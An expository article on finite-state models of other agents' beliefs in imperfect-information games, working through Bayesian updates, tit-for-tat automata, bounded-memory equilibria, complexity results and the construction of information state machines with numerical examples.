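# Finite-state models of other agents' beliefs in games with imperfect information

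## What a player has to track when others hold private information

A game has imperfect information when its players must choose without seeing everything that affects the outcome. In poker, each player sees their own cards and must judge the rest from how the others bet. Bidders in an auction and defenders of a computer network face a similar problem. To do well, a player needs a way to predict the others. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), Albrecht and Stone call this a model and define it as a function that takes part of the observed history of play and returns a prediction about another agent, such as its next action, its goals or its class of behaviour. Fictitious play, one of the oldest models, dates from 1951 and predicts that the other player will choose each action with a probability equal to its frequency in their play so far.

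Exact prediction can require a player to remember more and more information as the game goes on. A finite-state model limits what the player must remember to one of a fixed number of states. The player updates the state after each observed event and predicts from the current state alone. Two histories that lead to the same state give the same prediction, so the quality of the model depends on which histories it merges.

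### A guessing game

In each round of a toy game, another agent plays A or B while the player simultaneously guesses which. The player gains 1 for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. If the agent plays A with probability p, guessing A earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.6 at p = 0.8. The player can expect to gain only by knowing when p differs from 0.5. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) uses the same kind of reward for an assistant that has to anticipate which tool a person will reach for next while assembling furniture or performing cataract surgery.

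The general framework for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game. In the form that Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives it, the game consists of:

- a finite set of players, and a set of states of the world, one of which holds at any time;
- for each player, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of all the players;
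- a rule that gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the new state and those actions;
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and a probability distribution over starting states.

In each round the players act simultaneously, the state changes, and each player receives a private observation. With a single player, the framework becomes the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning under uncertainty. If everyone sees the state, it becomes an ordinary stochastic game. The textbook chapter *State Uncertainty* calls the general case a partially observable Markov game, while *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (Li, Hammar and colleagues, 2024) calls a close variant an asymmetric information stochastic game.

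A player's history is everything it has observed and done so far. After two rounds of the guessing game, it might be "guessed A, saw A; guessed A, saw B." A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. Since the players receive different observations, their histories differ, and each acts on information the others have not seen.

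### Updating a belief

A belief is a probability distribution over what a player cannot see. Suppose the player knows that the other agent follows one of two policies. The A-policy plays A with probability 0.8 in every round, and the B-policy plays A with probability 0.2. The player's initial belief assigns probability 0.5 to each policy.

To update a belief by Bayes' rule, the player multiplies the old belief in each policy by the probability that policy gives to the observed action, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If the first action is A, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the belief in the A-policy rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The chance of another A is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so guessing A earns 0.36 on average, whereas the first guess earned nothing on average. A second A would raise the belief to 0.94, while a B would return it to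 0.5. The rule fails only if every policy the player still thinks possible gives the observed action a probability of zero, because the products then add up to zero and can't be rescaled.

The other agent may also change its policy during the game. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues account for this with a second step, which adjusts the updated belief using the known probabilities of a switch. If the agent changes policy with probability 0.1 after each round, the belief of 0.8 after a first A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

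This small change greatly affects what the player must remember. If the policy stays fixed, the order of actions does not matter, and the number of As and Bs determines the belief, so ten rounds can lead to at most eleven different beliefs. When the policy can switch, recent actions count more than old ones. A followed by B gives a belief of 0.43 in the A-policy, while B followed by A gives 0.57. All four possible sequences of two actions lead to different beliefs.

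### How fast the histories multiply

The other agent's actions alone can form 2 sequences after one round, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. A full history also includes the player's own guesses, which matter if the other agent reacts to them. Ten rounds then allow 4¹⁰ histories, a little over a million. In general, the number of histories is the player's number of possible actions times its number of possible observations, all raised to the power of the number of rounds.

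The number of policies grows even faster, because a policy needs an entry for every history. Even without randomising, a plan for five rounds of the guessing game has to fix one guess at the start, two for the two things the player may have seen after one round, then four, eight and sixteen, for a total of 31. The formula in *State Uncertainty* therefore gives 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. If the game has no last round, the number of policies is infinite.

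A single player facing a hidden state can drop the history and keep only its belief about that state, which sums up everything in the history that matters for the future. The belief may still take infinitely many values, but it is one object of fixed size. This approach no longer works when a second player has its own observations.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In a slightly different game, the player is Ann and the other agent is Bob. The world is in state a or state b with equal probability. Ann and Bob each take a private reading of the state, and each reading is right with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Bob plays A if he thinks state a is more likely, and B otherwise. Ann has to guess his action.

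Ann reads a, so she believes the world is a with probability 0.8. Bob acts on his own reading, which matches hers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. She should therefore give probability 0.68 to Bob believing in a at 0.8, and 0.32 to Bob believing in it at 0.2. She needs this second-order belief, a belief about his belief, to predict his action. If she instead assumed that Bob shared her belief, she would expect A for certain.

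As long as Bob follows his reading, Ann can stop there. If he instead earns 1 whenever she guesses wrong, he wants to know what she will guess, which depends on her reading. He gives probability 0.68 to her having read a if he read a himself, and 0.32 if he read b. Ann does not know what he read, so she needs a belief about his belief about her reading. Bob can work this out too, so he needs a belief about that belief of hers, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

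Tracking another player's beliefs gets harder over many rounds. Li and colleagues describe how the players' beliefs about the state drift apart even from a common start, since each player updates on different observations. Each then needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, which also drift apart, and the result is an infinite hierarchy. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point in terms of histories. To predict Bob, Ann needs a joint belief about the world and everything Bob has seen, and in general no finite summary of her own history is enough. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) show in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* that a player with infinitely nested beliefs can in general approach the exact update but never complete it, even with more computing power.

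There are two well-known ways to handle the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, a planning problem whose hidden state includes models of the other agents, can cut it off at a chosen depth. The economist John Harsanyi represented it with a single label, the player's type. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* points out that each type still implies an infinite hierarchy, so his approach implicitly assumes that players reason to infinite depth.

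The regress arises only with some opponents, and many others are simpler. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues study oblivious opponents, whose choice of policy does not respond to the player. The player therefore does not need to model what such an opponent thinks of the player.

### Machines with a fixed memory

A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. In a deterministic machine, the table gives exactly one next state in each case. A finite-state controller is a finite-state machine that also chooses actions, and so carries out a policy. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines a controller by a finite set of nodes, a function that gives the probability of each action at each node, and another that gives the probability of each next node, given the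 current node, the action taken and the observation received. Both functions may be deterministic.

The standard small example comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In the repeated game, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and afterwards copies the other player's last move. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) describes it as a machine with two states, C and D:

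| State | Action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (start) | cooperate | C | D |
| D | defect | C | D |

After ten rounds, the other player may have made any of 1,024 sequences of moves. Tit-for-tat sorts these into two groups of 512 and treats every sequence in a group the same way. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses a general form of this idea, associating each node with the set of histories that reach it.

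Two states are enough to change what the players can achieve. If both ignore the past, the only equilibrium is permanent defection. An equilibrium here is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If both play tit-for-tat, which needs two states, they cooperate throughout. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) presents this outcome as an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán calculates that it is one only if each round counts for at least two thirds as much as the one before, because otherwise a player does better by alternating between defection and cooperation.

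### What a state can stand for

A machine's table does not determine what its states mean. For example, a machine for the guessing game might move to state 1 whenever the other agent plays A and to state 2 whenever that agent plays B. Researchers give such states at least four meanings, and the player's best guess depends on which one applies.

State 1 may record only that the last action was A. Zhu and Lin study strategies of this type, which choose an action based on the last K rounds and the current state of the game. Tit-for-tat needs K = 1. Such a label cannot be false, since it only records what happened, but anything older than K rounds is lost. These machines can also be larger than necessary. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a strategy based on the last two rounds generally has 16 states, but *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2019) reduces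 one such strategy, tit-for-two-tats, to three.

A state may also stand for a node of the other agent's own controller. If the agent strictly alternates between A and B, for example, state 1 means that its controller has reached the node that plays B, and the player should guess B with full confidence. Labeling the state this way is a claim about the agent's inner workings, and it is wrong if the agent runs on some other controller. It attributes no beliefs to the agent, which is why Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi class finite-state controllers among the "subintentional" models.

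In an information state machine, as built by Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues, each state is labeled with the player's belief about which policy the other agent follows. With the two policies and the switching described above, state 1 could be labeled with a belief of 0.74 in the A-policy. The next action is then A with probability 0.64, so the player should guess A, the opposite of the right guess against the alternating agent. The label is only approximate, since the exact belief after two As in a row is 0.84 and a two-state machine cannot represent the difference.

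Finally, a state may stand for the other agent's belief about the world or about the player. If Bob plays A exactly when his reading was a, then state 1 means that Bob believes a with probability 0.8. This is Bob's probability, whereas the 0.74 in the information state machine is the player's. This kind of model is harder to keep up to date, because Bob's belief changes with observations that the player never receives and has to infer from his actions.

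### Several meanings of "consistency"

The literature also uses one word, consistency, for several different requirements on such models.

- Tracking consistency requires the belief attached to a machine's state to stay within a fixed distance of the exact Bayesian belief after every possible history.
- Sample consistency requires a machine learned from data to reproduce every observation in those data, and so leaves open how it will do on histories outside them.
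- Equilibrium consistency requires the players' beliefs to follow by Bayes' rule from the strategies actually in play, with a limit argument for events of probability zero, where the rule by itself gives no answer.
- Empirical consistency, which Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026) define in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, requires a simplified model to predict the long-run frequencies that its user observes when everyone acts on their own models.

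Li and colleagues use a looser requirement for a player whose list of candidate strategies may not include the true one. The player's conjecture only has to match the observed feedback more closely than any other candidate on the list.

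## Deciding whether a finite model is enough

A finite model gives a player a finite list of situations to plan for, and standard methods can work out the best action in each. The player loses nothing by using the model if any two histories that share a state also lead the other agent to behave in the same way from then on. Neyman (1997), in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact number of states this requires. The smallest machine that carries out a strategy has one state for each distinct way the strategy can continue after a history. Tit-for-tat has two continuations, one that starts with cooperation and one that starts with defection, so it needs two states. A strategy that cooperates for 99 rounds and then defects forever needs 100 states.

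Some agents have infinitely many continuations from the player's point of view. Suppose the agent in the guessing game chose between the A-policy and the B-policy before the first round and never switches. The player's prediction then depends on the lead of As over Bs, which can be any whole number, so no finite machine reproduces it exactly. A machine with eleven states still comes very close. It records the lead from −5 to 5 and stays at −5 or 5 when the true lead goes further. Against the A-policy, it identifies the right policy in about 999 of every 1,000 rounds in the long run.

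### Playing against a fixed opponent

If the opponent's policy is known and fixed, the player can treat the opponent's actions as part of the randomness of the environment, which turns the game into a planning problem for one agent. *Best-response play in partially observable card games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2005) does this for a small version of poker. The deck has eight cards, numbered 1 to 8. A gambler and a dealer each put one coin in the pot, receive one card and have one coin left to bet. The gambler may bet first, in which case the dealer must call or fold. If the gambler passes, the dealer may bet, and the gambler must then call or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins the pot.

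The gambler can't see the dealer's card but can infer something about it from the dealer's policy. Suppose the gambler holds a 4 and passes, and the dealer bets. If the dealer bets only with a 7 or an 8, calling always loses 2 coins, so the gambler should fold and lose 1. If the dealer also bluffs with every 1, the dealer is equally likely to hold a 1, a 7 or an 8. Calling then loses only two thirds of a coin on average, so the gambler should call.

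The player can reach only a few beliefs in this game, because it is short and the opponent's bets are the only thing to observe after the deal. The player's own card and the betting so far determine the belief. The gambler decides at 16 such combinations of card and betting, since there are eight possible cards and the gambler acts either at the start or after the dealer bets. Oliehoek and colleagues treat each belief as a state of an ordinary decision problem and solve that problem exactly.

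In tests against equilibrium opponents, the computed best responses won an average of exactly 0.0625 coins per game as dealer and lost the same amount as gambler, matching the dealer's average win in equilibrium. No policy can do better against an equilibrium opponent, so the test confirmed the calculation but did not measure how much a best response would gain from a weaker player. Size also limits the approach, because even a finite set of beliefs can be far too large to list. The game tree of Texas Hold'em, for example, has about 10¹⁸ nodes.

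Even in games with no last round, Zhu and Lin show, a player needs only K rounds of memory against opponents who use K rounds. They assume that everyone sees the state of the game and all actions, and that later rewards count for less. The proof has four steps:

1. The opponents' next actions depend only on the current state and the last K rounds. Together these form a window.
2. The current window, the actions and the next state determine the next window. From the player's side, the windows are therefore the states of a finite Markov decision process.
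3. Take any strategy for the player, including one that uses the whole history. In each round and for each window, average its action probabilities over everything that may have happened before the window, weighted by likelihood. By induction, the averaged strategy gives every window and action the same probability in every round as the original did. It therefore earns the same expected reward, and older history has no value.
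4. A finite Markov decision process with discounting always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time. Here such a policy chooses an action from the window alone, so it is a K-memory strategy.

Against tit-for-tat, for example, the player never needs to remember more than the last round. If each round counts half as much as the one before, the best response is to alternate between defection and cooperation, as mentioned earlier. Alternating earns a total of 6.67, while constant cooperation and constant defection earn 6 each.

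When the opponents have memories of different lengths, the player needs a memory as long as the longest of theirs. Zhu and Lin also prove that for every finite K there is an equilibrium in which all players use K-memory strategies, possibly with randomisation. By the argument above, no player could gain in such an equilibrium by switching to an unlimited-memory strategy. The payoffs of each equilibrium can also still be achieved when the players have longer memories.

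A small machine is sometimes a better finite model than a window of recent rounds. It can be much smaller than the set of windows it replaces, as with tit-for-two-tats, and some small machines have no equivalent window at all. For example, an agent might play A with probability 0.8 in every later round if the player's first guess was A, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Three states are enough to model this agent, but no fixed number of recent rounds will always include the first guess. Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, give an efficient algorithm for computing how many past rounds a given machine's play depends on. If a player knows the opponent's machine and can follow its state, steps 2 to 4 apply to the machine's states in place of the windows. The best response then needs no more memory states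 than the opponent has.

### When the opponent's strategy is uncertain

Zhu and Lin show that if the opponent draws a strategy from a known list before the game starts, the best response may require unlimited memory, even if every strategy on the list has a short memory. The player faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the opponent's choice, so early observations may remain useful forever.

Replacing the list with a single average opponent would avoid this, but it can underestimate what a player who learns from the opponent's actions can earn. Zhu and Lin argue that the replacement works in repeated games when every strategy on the list ignores history, but they assume in their proof that the player ignores history too. In the guessing game, the average of the A-policy and the B-policy plays each action half of the time, so nobody can gain against it. But a player who has seen one action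 of the actual agent expects to earn 0.36 on the next guess.

An opponent may also choose its machine in order to be unpredictable. Neyman (2006), in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*, reports that when each side has two actions, as in the guessing game, a player needs roughly 2ᵏ states to predict an opponent who can use any machine with k states. If the player's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in k, the opponent can hold the player's average gain near zero. Prediction also takes time. Even with unlimited memory, the known guarantee of reliable prediction applies when the number of rounds is much larger than k log k. These are worst-case results for large k, and they don't rule out modelling an agent whose machine is known or who has no reason to hide it.

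### Reading a partner's moves as signals

A cooperative partner wants the player to predict correctly and can make prediction easier. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies Gnomes at Night, a maze game in which two players take turns moving a shared token to a treasure. Each player has a different set of walls and can't see the other's. One player, the seeker, knows where the treasure is, and the other, the helper, has to work out which way to move the token when the seeker is stuck.

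The seeker and helper are not allowed to talk, so the seeker signals with detours. The helper finds the shortest path between the start and end of the seeker's latest series of moves, using only the squares visited. It removes this path and treats the leftover moves as signals. For each of its own four moves, the helper has a small finite-state machine that accepts or rejects each leftover segment. The helper counts how many segments each machine accepts, discards moves that its own walls block, and makes the move with the highest count. Chen and colleagues call the combined device a finite-state transducer, a finite-state machine that produces outputs as it reads inputs.

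The helper's machines came from 100 sample paths in 9 × 9 mazes. Chen and colleagues then tested the helper on ten new layouts in each of two maze sizes, with five treasure positions per layout and 100 trials per position. A trial counted as a success if the token reached the treasure within 300 steps in the smaller mazes or 600 in the larger ones.

| Helper's method | Success in 9 × 9 mazes | Success in 12 × 12 mazes |
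|---|---|---|
| Essentially random moves | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Finite-state transducer | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Direct instructions from the seeker | 94.1% | 98.0% |

In the larger mazes, the transducer did almost as well as direct communication, even though its machines came from smaller mazes. This is possible because the machines take only the seeker's moves as input, and a detour means the same thing in any maze. Because of the signals, pairs using the transducer needed more steps than pairs who could communicate directly.

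A small finite model was enough here because the seeker put all the necessary information into its latest moves, so the helper did not have to remember earlier turns or represent what the seeker believed about the walls. However, the seeker was a program with a fixed signalling code. People's detours may be mistakes or may change in meaning, so the trials give little indication of how well the method would work with them.

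### Cooperation between players with limited memory

So far, a finite model has been a tool for the player. The other agent may also have limited memory, which can change how the game should be played.

Suppose two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly T rounds. Both should defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore brings no later reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In every equilibrium of the unrestricted game, the players defect in every round.

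A limit on memory can break this chain at its first step. Suppose both players use machines with fewer than T states, and both play grim trigger, a two-state strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. With the payoffs used earlier, a player would gain 2 by defecting only in the last round, but a machine with fewer than T states can't do this. As long as the opponent cooperates, the machine receives the same input in every round, so by round T it must have returned to an earlier state and must repeat an earlier action. If it has cooperated until then, it cooperates again. It could start defecting one round sooner, but this pays 5 + 1 over the last two rounds, the same as 3 + 3 for cooperating, and starting even earlier pays less. Neither player can gain by deviating, so cooperating in every round is an equilibrium.

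Neyman proved a much stronger result in 1985, which covers machines with many more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number k, if a game of T rounds is long enough and both players' limits lie between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With k = 10, for example, the players can have up to T¹⁰ states and still average at least 2.9 per round.

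Machines of that size could easily count to T, so something else has to prevent defection at the end. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual method as "exhausting" the machine. The players follow a pattern of moves so complicated that it takes up all their states, leaving none for counting. According to the paper, noise would destroy such a pattern. The result is therefore a weak guide to cooperation in practice, where players sometimes misread a move or make one by accident.

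The result depends on the limit on memory. Neyman's later survey shows that the result holds if at least one player's limit grows more slowly than exponentially in T. If both limits grow exponentially at a high enough rate, the players can carry out any strategy for the T-round game, and the only equilibrium outcome is again permanent defection.

It also matters whether memory is capped or costly. In Rubinstein (1986), *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game has no last round, and players prefer smaller machines when payoffs are equal. Mutual cooperation then can't be a solution. Players who always cooperate never use the states that punish defection, so each would remove them to save memory, and the other could then defect safely. But in Hernández and Solan (2014), *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, where memory has a cost and players can randomise over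 machines, every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves is possible in equilibrium. A modeller therefore needs to know what kind of memory limit a player has, since a model with unlimited memory may predict defection where the actual players cooperate.

### What it costs to find a good plan

Even when a good finite plan exists, finding it can be hard. For a single agent facing a hidden state and no last round, finding an optimal plan is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024), in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, note that even near-optimal plans cannot be computed in general when the agent's goal is to eventually reach a target state. Finding the best finite-memory plan is also undecidable if the size of the memory is not fixed in advance.

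This rules out a general method that always returns the exact optimum, but it doesn't rule out good approximations when later rewards count for less. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the rounds after the hundredth make up less than 0.003% of the total weight. The player can plan for 100 rounds and ignore the rest, although even that may take a very long time.

Planning for several agents at once is harder still. In a decentralised problem, the agents share a reward but each must act on its own observations. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan for a limited number of rounds is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, even with two agents, so no algorithm can solve all such problems in time polynomial in their size. The result applies to designing all the agents' policies together. If the partner's policy is fixed,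 the player faces a single-agent problem again.

Bose and colleagues study how much easier the problem becomes when every player has a fixed limit on memory, and prove that it stays hard even for one player with no memory. Their proof turns a logical formula into a game. The game picks one clause of the formula, and the player sets each variable to true or false without knowing which clause it is. The player wins if that clause is true, and can be sure of winning only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

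For any fixed number of players, an algorithm can decide whether an approximate equilibrium exists within the memory limits using a polynomial amount of storage, though it may take exponential time. If an equilibrium does exist, an idealised machine that can guess a solution and call a solver for NP problems can find it in polynomial time. Limiting memory thus makes an undecidable problem decidable, but large cases may still take too long.

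In these equilibria, no player can gain much by switching to another strategy *within the same memory limit*, but a player with more memory might still profit. Limited memory can also cause large losses. Bose and colleagues mention the Big Match, a classic game in which the players see everything but finite-memory strategies can do much worse than unrestricted ones. This does not contradict Zhu and Lin's equilibrium result, which relies on discounting, because the Big Match concerns average rewards over an infinite time.

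### When old observations stop mattering

Few real agents act on exactly the last K rounds. A short window can still be enough if old observations gradually lose their effect on the player's belief, a property known as forgetting or filter stability.

In the guessing game, the possibility that the agent switches policy brings the players' beliefs closer together. Suppose the agent switches with probability 0.1 after each round, and two players start with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 in the A-policy. After three As in a row, their beliefs are 0.80 and 0.87. If they see A, B, A, B instead, their beliefs are 0.26 and 0.49, which are further apart but lead to the same guess. The gap between their log odds shrinks by at least a fifth every round. If the agent never switches, an A followed by a B returns both players to their starting beliefs. In that case, a player who drops old rounds may lose information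 that would have stayed useful.

Forgetting can result from constant change in the hidden state. It can also result from observations so informative that a few recent ones reveal the state, whatever the player believed before.

With several players, a window also has to preserve what each player can infer about the others' private observations. Sang and Maheshwari (2026) study this case in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*. They split each player's information into a public part, which everyone sees, and a private part, then define a simplified game in which players use only the last ℓ updates of each part. This game has finitely many states and actions, so it has an equilibrium. They bound how much a player who uses the full history could gain in the original game by deviating from that equilibrium.

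The answer depends on three errors, each of which must shrink to zero as ℓ grows:

- f(ℓ) is the largest error in the belief that an observer would form from public information alone;
- fᵢ(ℓ) is the largest error in player i's own belief about the state and the others' private information;
- g(ℓ) is the largest change in the probabilities of the next public update when the players' older private information is dropped.

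All three use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If no reward exceeds r in size and δ is the discount factor, the terms of the bound add up to

ε(ℓ) = 2r / (1 − δ)² × [fᵢ(ℓ) + 4f(ℓ) + 4δg(ℓ)],

with the value of fᵢ for the player whose error is largest. No player can gain more than ε(ℓ) by deviating.

Guaranteeing a small loss can require a very large number of states. For example, let r = 1 and δ = 0.9, let both belief errors halve with each extra round of memory, and let g be zero. The bound is then 1,000 × 0.5^ℓ. With five rounds of memory it is about 31, which is uninformative because total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no deviation could gain more than 20. The bound first falls below 0.1 at 14 rounds. With four possible public updates per round, that means about 268 million windows. The actual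 loss may be much smaller than the bound.

The assumptions also exclude some important games. Sang and Maheshwari require that the belief based on public information not depend on the players' strategies. Poker violates this, because what a bet reveals about a player's cards depends on when that player bluffs. So does the earlier example in which Ann could learn Bob's reading from his action only because she knew his policy. The bound therefore does not cover many of the cases where a player most needs a model of the other agent.

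Sang and Maheshwari give an example that meets all their conditions, with errors that shrink geometrically. Two numbers determine the rate in that example: how much the current hidden state affects the next one, and how strongly a single observation can favour one state over another. Their product must be below 1. In the guessing game the product is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, yet the beliefs still converge. A player whose problem fails this test may still be able to use a short window, but needs to check by other means, such as comparing the short window's predictions with those of a longer one.

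### Questions to ask before choosing a finite model

- **Does the other agent react to the player?** If it does not, or reacts by a known fixed rule, a finite model may be exact. An agent that learns during the game can make any fixed model out of date.
- **What does the player know about the agent's policy?** A known machine can be followed state by state. If the player has only a list of possible policies, an information state machine can approximate the belief over the list. Without a list, the player has to learn a model from behaviour.
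- **How far back does the agent look?** A window suits an agent that responds to the last few rounds. If one early event can affect everything that follows, a machine with a state for that event is smaller and more accurate.
- **Does old evidence expire?** Frequent changes in the hidden state or very clear observations favour a short memory. A hidden state that never changes and gives only weak clues favours a counter or a full belief.
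- **How costly is a wrong prediction?** Two beliefs can differ a good deal and still recommend the same action, in which case merging them costs nothing in that round. Beliefs close to the point where the best action changes need finer distinctions.
- **Could an opponent exploit the player's limited memory?** Against a neutral agent or a helpful partner, a small average error may be acceptable. An opponent with a larger machine may find the rare histories on which the model fails and steer the game towards them.
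- **Can the player afford the number of states required?** A finite model can still be too large to store, to solve or to estimate from the available data.

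## Building the machine when the possible policies are known

A player with a list of the other agent's possible policies can build an information state machine before the game starts. The method of Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues takes as input the rules of the game, the list of policies, the probability of each switch between policies, and the largest belief error the player will tolerate. If the method succeeds, it returns a machine whose labels stay within that error after every possible history.

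The method assumes that the agent ignores the player when it chooses or changes its policy. Each policy may still react to whatever is visible in the game. In one test game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the visible state records both players' last moves, and one policy mostly copies the player's last move.

### Computing the exact belief

With n possible policies, the player's belief is a list of n probabilities, b₁ to bₙ, that add up to 1. The agent switches policy by a Markov chain, so its next policy depends only on its current one. Each entry Tᵢⱼ in a table T is the probability that an agent now following policy i will follow policy j in the next round.

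After each round the player has a new observation, which consists of the visible state of the game and the action the agent took in it. Let αᵢ be the probability that policy i gives to that action in that state. The player then updates the belief in two steps:

1. Condition on the action by Bayes' rule. The new belief in policy i is αᵢbᵢ / D, where D = α₁b₁ + … + αₙbₙ is the probability the player gave to the action beforehand.
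2. Allow for a switch. The belief in policy j becomes the sum, over all policies i, of the conditioned belief in i times Tᵢⱼ.

In the plain version of rock-paper-scissors, the agent has four policies. Three of them each avoid one move and play the other two with equal probability, and the fourth plays every move a third of the time. If a player starts with a belief of 0.25 in each policy and sees rock, the probability of the policy that avoids rock drops to 0. But if the agent changes policy half of the time, choosing equally among the other three, the second step of the update, which accounts for switching, raises that probability to 0.17. No policy stays ruled out, because the agent may have just switched to it.

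### Tracking consistency

An information state machine replaces this calculation with a table of next states. It starts in a state labelled with equal belief in every policy, and the player uses the current state's label as its belief.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between each policy's probability in the label and in the exact belief. They call this sum total variation distance, but it is twice the total variation distance in Sang and Maheshwari's bound. If there are two policies, and one has probability 0.60 in the label and 0.55 in the exact belief, the label is off by 0.05 for each policy and the sum is 0.1.

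Tracking consistency requires that this distance never exceed a bound λ, and a machine that meets this requirement is called "λ-consistent". The requirement covers infinitely many histories, so nobody can test it by trying them all.

### Checking one edge at a time

An edge is a move from one state to the next on a given observation. A machine has finitely many edges, so the method checks edges instead of histories. An edge from state m to state m′ passes if the exact update takes every belief within λ of m's label to a belief within λ of the label of m′.

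If every edge passes the check, the whole machine is tracking consistent. The proof is by induction on the number of observations. Before the first observation, the label equals the exact belief. Suppose the label is within λ of the exact belief after k observations. The check on the next edge covers every belief within λ of the current label, including the exact one. Since that edge passes, the exact belief after k + 1 observations is within λ of the next label.

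To check an edge, a solver searches for a belief that violates the requirement. Such a belief b must meet three conditions:

- it gives the observation a probability above zero;
- its distance from the label of m is at most λ;
- its distance from the label of m′ after the update is more than λ.

The last condition looks awkward because the update divides by D, which depends on b. Multiplying both sides by D removes the division. If cⱼ is the probability that the label of m′ gives to policy j, the condition becomes

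Σⱼ | Σᵢ Tᵢⱼαᵢbᵢ − cⱼD | > λD.

Everything inside the absolute values is now a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. Each absolute value has two cases, one for each sign, which standard solvers such as Z3 and Gurobi can search. If the solver proves that no violating belief exists, the edge passes. The formula printed in the paper omits the condition that no bᵢ is negative. An implementation needs to add it, because otherwise a solver could reject a good edge based on a "belief" with negative probabilities.

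### The construction algorithm

The algorithm starts with one state and adds others as it needs them:

1. Create the starting state, label it with equal belief in every policy, and put it on a list of states to process.
2. Take a state m from the list. For each observation that at least one policy can produce, compute the exact update of m's label.
3. Check an edge from m to an imaginary state that has exactly this updated belief as its label. If the edge does not pass, stop and report failure.
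4. Find the existing state whose label is closest to the updated belief. If it is within λ and an edge from m to it passes the check, add that edge.
5. Otherwise create a new state with the updated belief as its label, add the edge, and put the new state on the list.
6. When the list is empty, return the machine.

Every edge in the finished machine has passed the check, so the machine is tracking consistent. However, the algorithm may report failure at step 3, or it may keep creating states forever. A player who stops it after an hour can't tell whether it would have finished later.

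### A machine with three states

In the guessing game, the A-policy plays A with probability 0.8 and the B-policy plays A with probability 0.2. Suppose the agent keeps its current policy with probability 0.65 after each round, and let λ be 0.1. Since there are only two policies, the probability the player assigns to the A-policy determines the player's whole belief, and this probability may be wrong by at most 0.05.

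The belief starts at 0.5. If the first action is A, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.8, and the possible switch then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. If the first action is B, the same two steps give 0.41. Neither value is within 0.05 of an existing label, so the algorithm creates a state for each.

A second A raises the exact belief from 0.59 to 0.606, which is close enough to 0.59 that the algorithm tries an edge back to the same state. A B after an A gives 0.429, and the algorithm tries an edge to the state labelled 0.41. The updated belief rises steadily with the old one, so checking the two ends of each range is enough here and no solver is needed. The results for an observed A are:

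| Current state | Beliefs the check covers | The same beliefs after an A | Range allowed by the label 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.50) | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.580 to 0.599 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Last action A (0.59) | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.597 to 0.613 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Last action B (0.41) | 0.36 to 0.46 | 0.558 to 0.582 | 0.54 to 0.64 |

All three edges pass, and by symmetry so do the edges for an observed B. The algorithm stops with three states, and the machine never returns to the starting state after the first round. From then on, the player needs to remember only the agent's last action.

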